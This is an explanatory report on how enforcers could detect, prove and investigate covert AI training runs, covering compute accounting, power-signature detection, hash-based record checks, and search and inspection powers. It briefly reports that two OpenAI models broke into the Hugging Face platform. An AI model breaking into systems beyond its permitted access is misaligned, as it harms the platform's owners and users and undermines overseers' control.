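Compute accounting is a way to check that a known site did nothing except its declared work. It resembles an audit of a warehouse, with chip-hours instead of goods. One chip working for one hour is one chip-hour. In the simplest version that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would proceed as follows:

1. They count the site's chips and use meters to record how long the chips were active.
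2. The owner declares every job that ran on them.
3. The inspectors check that the declared jobs really took place.
4. They work out how many operations each job needed, and divide by the number that an efficiently used chip performs in an hour.
5. They subtract the resulting chip-hours from the metered total.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and the meters show them active for all 720 hours of a 30-day month, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. The owner says the site only answered customers' requests using an existing model, and this work explains 5.0 million. The other 2.2 million are missing. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, they come to:

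2.2 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about three times the draft treaty's cap. If the assumptions hold, the inspectors have proved that the site did undeclared computing, but not what it computed. The chips could have trained a banned model or done work for a customer the owner didn't want to name. If investigators also found the experiment log described earlier, a separate calculation from its figures of 100 billion weights and 5.3 trillion tokens would give the same total, and the owner would have much more trouble explaining the undeclared computing.

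The result depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. If the declared work ran at 28 per cent of rated speed instead of 40, it would explain all 7.2 million chip-hours. This is plausible because answering requests often uses chips less efficiently than training does. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and the hardware. They recommend that inspectors assume high efficiency, so that a violator cannot hide work by running the declared jobs faster than expected. This assumption can make an honest but inefficient owner look guilty, and they suggest that inspectors could offer such owners technical help.

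The margin for error also shrinks as sites grow. At the speed assumed here, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 700,000 chip-hours, or about 10 per cent of this site's monthly capacity. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would take about 1 per cent, and no published method comes close to that accuracy.

Owners may exploit the uncertainty by declaring the same job twice, or by submitting code padded with calculations that the chips never performed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical ways to monitor and restrict the use of AI chips, cites a warning from Casper and colleagues that ambiguities in how to count computation create loopholes.

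Records that cloud companies already keep allow a rougher form of accounting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that these companies report each customer's total computing to the Bureau of Industry and Security twice a year, backed by bills and usage records. It also distinguishes the computing a customer does over a period from the capacity available to it at a given moment. The US remote-access rule concerns capacity. In the example, the missing chip-hours equal an average of about 3,060 chips running over the month, four times the rule's threshold of roughly 760 H100-equivalents. But that would be a breach only if the customer belonged to an embargoed country and the supplier knew it, and the meters can't show either.

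### Telling training from other work

Training makes a site's power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. The chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Power use also rises and falls when chips answer requests, but not at regular intervals.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulated five-minute recordings from a whole site, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The paper also tests eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective was to vary the amount of work between one exchange and the next. About one in eight runs disguised this way would go undetected however long the meter ran. But in a small real training test, the disguise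 required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. At a site that also does compute accounting, the operator would have to explain nearly twice as many chip-hours.

These results come from a model of a data centre, and nobody has yet repeated them at a real one. The method also needs at least two meter readings a second. Electricity companies typically record use every 15 minutes or every hour, so an investigator couldn't apply it to past billing records. Kimpson and colleagues also caution that some other kinds of software have a regular cycle similar to the one their program detects.

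Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of only one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. From five seconds of recording, they could tell training, answering requests and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy. When they disguised training by making small updates between ordinary requests, a detector not trained on this disguise caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights raised the detection rate to at least 98 per cent.

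A chip can also report its own power use, but Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an owner who controls the software could invent the readings or replay old ones. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem but requires physical access, and probably a permanent presence at the site. Even a perfect probe would show only that training was happening, and the draft treaty allows some training.

### Checking the declared work with hashes and samples

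An owner with 2.2 million chip-hours to explain might invent a job. Inspectors could expose the lie by rerunning parts of the supposed job, provided the owner can't change the records in the meantime.

Cryptographic hashes reveal such changes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing anything in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the contents. The owner can therefore give inspectors the hash today and keep the file secret. If the inspectors later need to examine the file, they recalculate the hash and check whether it matches the original.

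*SciCheck* (2026) combines hashes with random checks. The developer saves snapshots of the model throughout training and records their hashes before a random draw decides which segments of the run to check. The checker loads the snapshot from the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training steps on the same data, and compares the result with the snapshot from the end. If the developer reported the segment honestly, the two match except for tiny rounding differences. To save space, the developer then deletes the segments that were not drawn. That may suit a scientific journal, but an enforcer who became suspicious a year later would want the deleted segments.

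Random checks are efficient even for an enormous set of records. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* checks have a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of finding at least one false record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who had falsified 0.1 per cent of the records, however many records there were.

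Random checks are much less likely to catch a falsehood confined to one place. A forger could join the records of two genuine runs and present them as one long run. Only the segment at the join would be false, so if the record had 10,000 segments, 100 random checks would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Choi and colleagues developed further tests for this sort of cheating. One checks whether a snapshot remembers the data it has supposedly just seen, because a model temporarily remembers its most recent training data unusually well. Their tests caught all the attacks then known, but Baker and colleagues note that someone may invent new ones.

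A matching hash proves only that the record hasn't changed. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger in which each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so altering one entry invalidates all later ones. The paper acknowledges that the ledger doesn't show the training was done correctly. An owner who writes false records from the start will still have consistent hashes, so inspectors need to repeat some of the training.

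Repeating the work requires someone to load the weights. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee's computer reruns the training steps from the developer's saved weights. To keep such a computer from leaking secrets, Baker and colleagues propose using a small group of machines that both sides guard. Inspectors would supply the hardware and run the tests. The owner would control what left the room, ideally only a pass or fail result, so the enforcer would get its proof without holding the weights.

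Cankaya and colleagues want to go further and hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The owner would have to keep the originals and produce any that an auditor asked for. A violator could still train a model in secret, but would have trouble getting the finished model out unrecorded. This is still only a design, but they think a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

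### Which methods an enforcer could use today

| Method | Stage of development | Needs a known site? | Needs the owner's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, billing and power records | In use | No | No, if suppliers hold copies |
| Logs and messages | In use | Usually | No, if investigators can seize them |
| Testimony | In use | No | No |
| Compute accounting | Rough versions possible from cloud records | Yes | Yes |
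| Power signatures | Simulations and single-chip tests | Yes | Yes, for access to the power supply |
| Re-running samples | Research prototypes | Yes | Yes |
| Hashing all of a site's traffic | Design only | Yes | Yes |

The newer methods could help an honest company prove its innocence, or expose cheating at a declared site. They would be little use against a state's secret programme, because the enforcer would have neither a known site nor a cooperative owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research, but that physical inspections could often substitute for them. In the two years since, research has produced better prototypes, but physical inspections are still necessary.

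Refusing to cooperate could count as evidence. Baker and colleagues mention that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state obstructs them, and that an AI agreement could make obstruction itself a breach. The enforcer would then only have to prove that the owner failed to keep a record or give inspectors access. For ambiguous findings such as the missing chip-hours, they suggest first requesting clarification, then investigating more closely if the answer is poor, and eventually shutting down the chips temporarily.

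### How separate findings add up

Most cases will rest on several pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive. In the invented example of the 10,000 candidate sites, a site flagged by the first test had only a 2.2 per cent chance of being a covert project. Suppose investigators then find invoices showing that the owner of one flagged site bought AI chips through a company with no other customers. Such evidence is 20 times more likely if the site is a covert project than if it is not. A former technician also describes large training runs there, which is 50 times more likely if the site is a covert project.

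The investigators can combine these findings by turning the probability into odds. A 2.2 per cent chance is odds of about 1 to 44. If the findings are independent, multiplying the odds by 20 and then by 50 gives 1,000 to 44, or roughly 23 to 1.

| Evidence against the flagged site | Chance that it is a covert project |
|---|---|
| The first test only | 2.2% |
| First test and invoices | 31% |
| First test and technician | 53% |
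| First test and both, if independent | 96% |

The last figure is too high if both findings have the same source. Suppose the technician also supplied the invoices. If he is lying about the training runs, he may have forged the invoices too. In the worst case, they add nothing to his word, and the chance falls back to 53 per cent. Investigators should therefore get the invoices from the seller or its bank. The same problem arises when two intelligence agencies have unknowingly relied on the same informant, or when ten news articles repeat one leak.

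The factors of 20 and 50 are also made up, and a real investigator would have very little data for estimating them. If both were half as large, the result would be 85 per cent. Courts have been wary of such arithmetic. In *R v Adams* (1996), a rape case that relied on DNA evidence, the English Court of Appeal criticised using this formula in front of a jury and preferred that jurors weigh evidence by common sense. The calculation is more useful to investigators deciding which site to pursue or whether to seek a second witness.

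The overall probability of a violation can also be high when there is no evidence for one element of the offence. The prosecution has to prove each element, so ten invoices showing that a company owned the chips can't make up for having no evidence that its managers knew what the chips were doing.

### What the violator knew

Whether a breach leads to prison, a fine or nothing often depends on what the violator knew. US export law reserves criminal penalties for wilful violations, which generally means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The government can impose civil penalties for many export violations without proving knowledge, but according to Grunewald, the Bureau of Industry and Security is reportedly reluctant to do so unless it has evidence that the company knew.

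Physical evidence can point to a violation without access to a company's internal files. The research firm TechInsights took apart an AI chip made by the Chinese company Huawei and concluded that it appeared to come from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei with such chips. TSMC then reported the matter to the US authorities, but by then millions of chips had reached China. According to Reuters, which Grunewald cites, TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion. However, the chip could not show whether anyone at TSMC had known who the real customer was.

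Messages are the most direct evidence of knowledge. An instruction to split a job into parts that each stay below a reporting limit suggests that the sender knew the limit. False labels can be just as incriminating. In a smuggling case that the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors alleged that workers had replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with labels from an invented company. Secrecy alone is weaker evidence, since companies also use code names and delete messages to protect lawful projects.

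Enforcers can act in advance to make it easier to prove later what a company knew. The Bureau of Industry and Security sometimes writes to exporters to warn them about particular customers, and a company that has received such a letter can hardly plead ignorance. Scher suggests that, under a research ban, high-risk organisations submit regular statements from five or more employees in different divisions, each declaring that no restricted research is under way or planned. If a statement turned out to be false, the enforcer could ask each signatory what they knew when they signed it.

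If an organisation carried out a large training run under a ban, somebody there must have known about it, because nobody trains a model on three thousand chips for a month by accident. It is harder to establish who knew. The engineer who started the job may have believed it was approved, and a cloud company may have rented out the chips without knowing what its customer was doing.

### Getting the evidence into court

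A court also has to be satisfied that the evidence is what the prosecution says it is. Investigators therefore keep a chain of custody, a written record of who has held each item and what they did with it. For a computer, they normally copy the drive, calculate a hash of the copy and work only on duplicates. If the hash still matches at trial, nobody has altered the copy since. US federal rules let a qualified person certify this in writing, so the prosecution often doesn't need to call a technical witness.

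An American judge will usually admit evidence despite gaps in the chain of custody if a reasonable jury could find it genuine, but the defence can then argue that it deserves little weight. It could make that argument about a drive that an employee kept at home for six months, because the hash can reveal only changes made after investigators copied the drive. The enforcer would also need to show who installed the power meters and that their seals were intact. Otherwise, the owner could blame a faulty reading for the missing chip-hours.

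Secret intelligence is harder to use in court. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, American prosecutors can ask a judge to let them replace a secret document with an unclassified summary. The judge has to refuse if the summary would substantially weaken the defence, and the government may then have to choose between revealing its source and dropping the charge. Criminal defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, so a report from an unnamed spy generally can't replace testimony.

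When agencies cannot reveal intelligence in public, they often use it only as a lead. An intercepted call might reveal the address of a data centre, and the police would then gather evidence they can show in public, such as invoices and witness statements. Defence lawyers object when prosecutors conceal how an investigation began, because they cannot challenge an unlawful interception they don't know about. International inspectors also depend on such leads. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies, according to Baker and colleagues.

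Disputes between states seldom reach a court, but the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) shows that a court can establish what a government knew without access to its files. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not search Albania for evidence, and the International Court of Justice held that a state in that position may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania's control of its territory did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines. But Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts testified that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying them, so the court held it responsible. A state accused of hiding a data centre could face a similar argument based on power lines, chip deliveries and guards, if it accepted the court's jurisdiction.

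## What powers to search, inspect and question would investigators need?

The people running a covert AI project hold most of the evidence that could prove it. Investigators who want the experiment logs, the messages or a straight answer from an engineer usually need a legal power to demand them. The argument for giving them one runs as follows:

1. Outside traces can justify suspicion but rarely prove a breach.
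2. The suspects control most of the evidence that could.
3. People who are hiding a breach will not hand that evidence over voluntarily.
4. An enforcer therefore cannot stop them without the power to compel disclosure, enter a site or question staff.

Only 4 or 5 of the 204 sites flagged in the false-alarm example were real projects, which supports the first premise. Harack, Trager and colleagues make a similar point about treaties in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think satellites and spying have limited use unless the state being monitored cooperates, because one state cannot reliably learn in detail what another is computing.

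Scher and colleagues considered letting owners declare their chips voluntarily but rejected the idea because some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Reliance on disclosure has already drawn a complaint in the EU. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to write the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. A company concealing a crime would not publish such a post.

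The conclusion is a little too strong, because an informant can sometimes bring the records out without a search. A power to enter buildings is also useless until investigators know which building to enter. The argument supports only targeted powers, which an enforcer uses against a particular company or site for a stated reason. Monitoring everyone would need a separate justification.

### What the European Commission can demand

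The EU has gone furthest in giving a regulator powers designed for AI. These powers apply to general-purpose models, and the European Commission exercises them through its AI Office. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that they became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to supply its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model and request access to it, including the source code. Under Article 101, the maximum fine for refusing access is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is the same as for breaking the underlying rules. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, but it might still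 refuse access if the evidence would expose something worse.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, the servers that host it and the same level of access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators look at. An EU investigator who has already identified a suspect may therefore be able to examine the code and weights, if they still exist.

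Developers have some protection. The Commission must give them at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount. But in urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings.

The power to enter a building comes from *Article 75a*, a July 2026 amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act. Articles 91 and 92 don't mention it. AI Office staff may enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms during an inspection. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not ask whether the inspection is necessary.

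The power of entry covers AI systems, meaning finished products, but not the models themselves. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the covered systems as those built on a model from the same company and those inside very large online platforms or search engines. A developer that sells a chatbot based on its own model is therefore covered, but investigators can inspect only its premises in the EU, and many of the largest training sites are in the United States.

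A covert project could also fall outside the Act's definitions. The Act's text, as published by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. A developer who trained a model in secret and never released it could argue that the Commission had no right to evaluate it.

The AI Office is also short of people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to known providers of general-purpose models, which are the easiest companies to find.

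### Subpoenas and search warrants in the United States

The United States has no comparable regulator. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that American oversight of advanced AI increasingly relies on older legal powers and informal coordination. Investigators have four main tools:

| Power | What investigators must show | Who approves it | Warning to the suspect |
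|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena for records or testimony | Relevance to a lawful inquiry | An agency, or a prosecutor working with a grand jury | Yes, if the suspect receives it |
| Criminal search warrant | Probable cause that evidence of a crime is in a particular place | A judge | None needed |
| Administrative warrant | That the site fits a neutral inspection plan | A judge | None needed |
| Warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business | That a law authorises and limits such inspections | The legislature, in advance | None needed |

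A subpoena is the easiest of these powers to obtain. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand records just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law, as long as the demand is relevant and not too vague. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department subpoena records and question witnesses under oath to enforce export rules, including those on AI chips.

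The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers only people, so a company cannot refuse a subpoena on the ground that its records would incriminate it. An engineer can refuse to answer questions on that ground. Prosecutors can overcome the refusal by promising not to use the testimony or anything derived from it against the engineer, but they then need independent evidence to prosecute them.

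A subpoena served on a suspect relies on the suspect to search for the evidence, so subpoenas work better against suppliers. A cloud company's bills could show how many chip-hours a customer bought, and the company has less reason to hide them. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited this doctrine in a case about mobile-phone location records. Computing bills reveal much less than a person's movements, so a subpoena would probably still be enough to obtain them. Investigators would probably need a warrant for the files a customer stores in the cloud.

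A search warrant lets investigators seize a laptop or copy a server before anyone can wipe it. Judges already issue warrants to AI companies. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) refers to one served on OpenAI. But an American warrant does not authorise a search of a building abroad, so investigators need the host country's help to carry one out.

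### Inspection without suspicion

Fire and factory inspectors could not do their work if they needed evidence of a crime before every visit. American courts have therefore allowed some inspections on weaker grounds, and three Supreme Court cases set the limits.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor refused to let a federal safety inspector into the working areas of his business. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant, but held that the agency could get one just by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

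This could help with the flagged sites in the earlier example, where the first test alone would not justify a criminal warrant. If Congress created a programme to inspect, say, every building with a steady power demand above 5 MW, a judge could approve a visit to each one without any evidence against its owner. But investigators could not use the programme as a cover for an ordinary criminal search, because they would need probable cause once they were mainly looking for evidence against a particular suspect.

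*New York v. Burger* (1987) went further, upholding a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that uncovered stolen vehicles. The Court reasoned that dismantling vehicles was a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners can expect little privacy. HuffPost (2015) sets out the conditions for such inspections: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the scheme must be regular and predictable enough to substitute for a warrant.

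In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend this exception to hotels. A city ordinance let the police inspect guest registers on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the ordinance because owners had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before they faced punishment. It said the police could use a simple subpoena instead, and guard the register if they feared the owner would alter it before a ruling. A law on AI records could likewise bar a company from altering its logs until a judge had ruled.

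### Could AI developers count as closely regulated?

By 2015 the Supreme Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle dismantling. The Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, relied on *Burger* in a case about firearms dealers. It is unclear which other industries qualify. The Tenth Circuit (2024), for example, sent a dispute over a Kansas kennel law back to a lower court to decide whether the business was closely regulated.

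The Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary of the Kansas case lists the factors that the judges considered relevant. The lack of any history of warrantless inspections weighs against allowing them at AI developers. So does the limited extent of regulation, since most federal oversight is informal. The evidence is mixed on whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes. California and New York require developers to publish safety plans, and the EU has new inspection powers, but none of these measures allows routine entry without a warrant.

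The danger to the public is the factor that most favours inspection. In *Patel* the Court noted that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare, whereas the case for an AI training ban is that a breach could be catastrophic. A lack of regulatory history would not necessarily rule out warrantless inspection. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court said it would be absurd if a new industry such as nuclear power could never face such inspection merely because its regulation was recent.

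A court would therefore probably reject the label for AI developers today, but might accept it after Congress passed a detailed licensing law with fixed rules for inspections. Business groups would resist. Google argued in *Patel* that the exception did not apply, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York Second Circuit* objects to a lower court's broad reading of it. Developers would also object that inspections could expose their trade secrets. Lawfare reports that xAI challenged a California law requiring it to publish information about its training data, claiming that the state was taking its property without compensation. Showing trade secrets to inspectors bound to secrecy would do less damage than publishing them, since a trade secret keeps its value as long as competitors do not learn it.

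Even if the government won, it would gain little against a covert project. A licensed data centre would have to admit inspectors, but an unlicensed one would look like a warehouse, and its owner would claim it was one. Investigators would still need a warrant to enter it.

### Current bills and the White House accord

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

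| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on access because it would have evaluators work on site. They could notice things that a requested document would leave out, such as a team whose work nobody will discuss. But the draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

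Six companies have accepted a milder form of checking. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, they are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters named the companies in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until a month later. An auditor hired by a company has no power to search it, and the company can end the contract.

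Akerman, a law firm, points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that developers follow their own safety plans. An Illinois bill, SB 315, would require independent audits every year, and was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026.

All these measures concern companies the government already knows about. They could expose a secret team inside OpenAI, but would not help find an undeclared data centre.

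### Inspections between states

No state can send police into another, so treaties have to create a right of access in advance. The strongest such right is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. It may cover sensitive equipment or limit access to certain rooms, but it must then make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

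Scher notes that no state has ever exercised this right. The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention without demanding an inspection. States may have held back for several reasons. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to be innocent. The suspect may also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's military sites. Diplomats can raise their doubts more quietly through consultations. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that.

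Nuclear inspectors have more experience with hidden sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally focused on material that states had declared. Its Additional Protocol, approved in 1997, lets inspectors visit other places to look for undeclared material, normally with 24 hours' notice. Scher and colleagues report that 144 states allowed such visits as of June 2025.

The IAEA can also ask for a "special inspection" when ordinary visits are not enough. In 1993 it demanded one in North Korea, after intelligence and its own measurements suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it had admitted. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal alerted the world, but the inspectors never got the access they wanted, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

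Nuclear inspectors can also rely on physical traces that AI inspectors would not have. In 2003 Iran refused for months to let the IAEA take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran and altered the building in the meantime. When the inspectors finally took samples, they still found particles of enriched uranium. But chips that performed a banned training run look the same as chips that did not, and an operator can erase the logs in hours.

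### What the draft AI agreement would allow

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which no state has adopted, borrows from both systems:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention: challenge inspection | IAEA Additional Protocol | Draft AI agreement: challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Any member state, unless three-quarters of the council object within 12 hours | The IAEA | The council, by consensus |
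| Time until access | Up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country | Usually 24 hours, or 2 hours during a visit already under way | 24 hours after the council's decision |
| Yearly limit | None | None | 20 per country |
| Use so far | Never | Routine | Not adopted |

The 24-hour deadline is strict. During the wait, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches would make it harder to smuggle out a drive with the weights, but someone inside could still delete them.

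The rule for approving inspections is a much bigger weakness. The draft allows an inspection only if everyone on the council agrees, whereas the chemical convention allows one unless a large majority stops it. The United States and China, the council's first members, could therefore each block an inspection of their own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. These concessions might persuade the two governments to sign, but they remove most of the protection against a secret programme run by either of them.

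The yearly limit would also slow inspections. If the 204 flagged sites in the earlier example were all in one country, checking them at 20 a year would take about ten years, so inspectors would first have to narrow the list by other means.

The draft would enforce its research ban more by monitoring researchers than by inspecting buildings. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on prohibited subjects or now work on related ones. They would also track these researchers' employment and place full-time auditors in high-risk organisations. Another version of the text, *Article IX* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds tracking of researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Interviewing each of them once a year would mean about 20 interviews per working day, which is feasible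 for two large governments.

One precedent for the auditors is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. For known companies, however, Scher gives higher priority to having an AI system read all the code and report only signs of prohibited research. Human inspectors would then see fewer trade secrets, but they would need to be sure the company had submitted all its code and could not trick the AI reviewer.

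### Interviews, international warrants and stings

Scher's catalogue, from June 2026, lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a ban on AI research. Eight of them target covert projects, and he sorts these by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits:

| Priority | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whistleblowers |
| 2 | Intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets |
| 3 | Intelligence gathering to find unknown targets |
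| 4 | Interviews with researchers and officials |
| 5 | International search warrants and inspections |
| 6 | Public orders from leaders to comply |
| 7 | Polygraphs and other lie detection |
| 8 | Sting operations |

Interviews rank fairly high and would be easy to introduce. Investigators would ask researchers whether they had done prohibited work since the ban began, and could compare the answers of people who worked together. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from foreign interrogators, but it would defeat the purpose of the interview if that country were running the secret project. UN inspectors met this problem in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, when many scientists would not talk without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room.

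An international warrant would let investigators search properties, computers and files. National police might go easy on a project their government favoured, while foreign police might use searches to spy. Scher therefore suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve each search. A state that wanted to protect a project could withhold that consent or keep the investigators out, so such warrants would work best against private violators in cooperative countries.

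In a sting, an undercover officer might pose as the head of a secret project and try to recruit researchers, or ask a data-centre owner to rent out chips without a contract. Police already use stings against drug dealers and people seeking materials for weapons. Stings are better at catching willing helpers than at finding a project that already has its staff and chips. The target may also claim entrapment. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant was inclined to commit the crime before the government approached him. But stings could make it harder for a real project to recruit, since people would fear that any offer might come from the police.

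Polygraphs rank just above stings. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. A more reliable test would also make interviews and public statements more credible.

### Refusals and tip-offs

An owner who refuses to cooperate may be hiding a banned training run, a customer's secrets or something merely embarrassing. In American law, a criminal jury may not hold a defendant's silence at trial against him, but a civil court may draw an unfavourable conclusion from a refusal to testify. The EU fines the refusal itself, so it doesn't have to decide what the refusal implies.

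When one state raises a concern about another, the draft gives the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. Missing those deadlines would be a reasonable ground for closer inspection but a poor one for an attack, because governments also keep foreigners out of lawful military sites.

When several people must approve a search, someone may tip off the suspect. Before the AI Office inspects a company under Article 75a, it has to inform the authority of the country concerned, and it may also need a national judge's approval. An international inspection would involve even more people. Scher proposes short notice, but surprise is hard to combine with the safeguards that make a search legitimate. Investigators can reduce the loss of evidence by getting copies from suppliers first. If the suspect then deletes the originals, the deletion is evidence of obstruction.

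### What went wrong in Iraq

Iraq deceived investigators before the Gulf War of 1991. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre but missed secret weapons work, some of it at the same site. This failure was a main reason for the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Before the invasion of 2003, investigators deceived themselves about Iraq's weapons.

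In 2002 American and British intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Some of the evidence came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American officials relied on his story without questioning him themselves, and he later admitted making it up. An official British review in 2004 found that much of the intelligence came from a few human sources, some of them unreliable.

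Analysts also misread physical evidence. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium. Experts at the US Energy Department correctly judged that the tubes were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets. Investigators could make the same kind of mistake with AI chips, which also have lawful uses.

Iraq made the error worse by obstructing UN inspectors for years, which many officials took as a sign that it still had weapons to hide. American investigators later concluded that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stockpiles in the 1990s but wanted Iran to believe that he might still have some.

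UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites, including some that foreign intelligence agencies had recommended. They found no stockpiles and asked for several more months. The invasion began in March 2003, before they could finish.

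## Is surveillance to catch covert AI work compatible with civil liberties?

In surveillance, an enforcer watches a whole group, most of whose members have done nothing wrong, in the hope of noticing the few who have. The UN inspectors in Iraq, by contrast, were investigating one government that many states already suspected. Chip registries, cloud companies' usage reports and yearly interviews with AI researchers are all forms of surveillance. How much they harm civil liberties depends on who is in the group and what the enforcer learns about them.

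| Group under watch | Rough size | What the enforcer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of data centres above 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 sites | Chips, power use, declared jobs |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 people | Code, work messages, interviews |
| All researchers relevant to frontier AI | Tens of thousands | Jobs, travel, publications |
| All software engineers and AI chip company staff | Tens of millions | The same, for a whole profession |
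| Everyone | 8 billion | Potentially everything |

Scher's range for the people who matter to a research ban extends to the tens of millions in the fourth row.

American judges would probably allow close monitoring of large data centres, since monitoring them reveals little about anyone's private life. They would allow much less monitoring of people, and a ban on AI research mostly restricts what people do.

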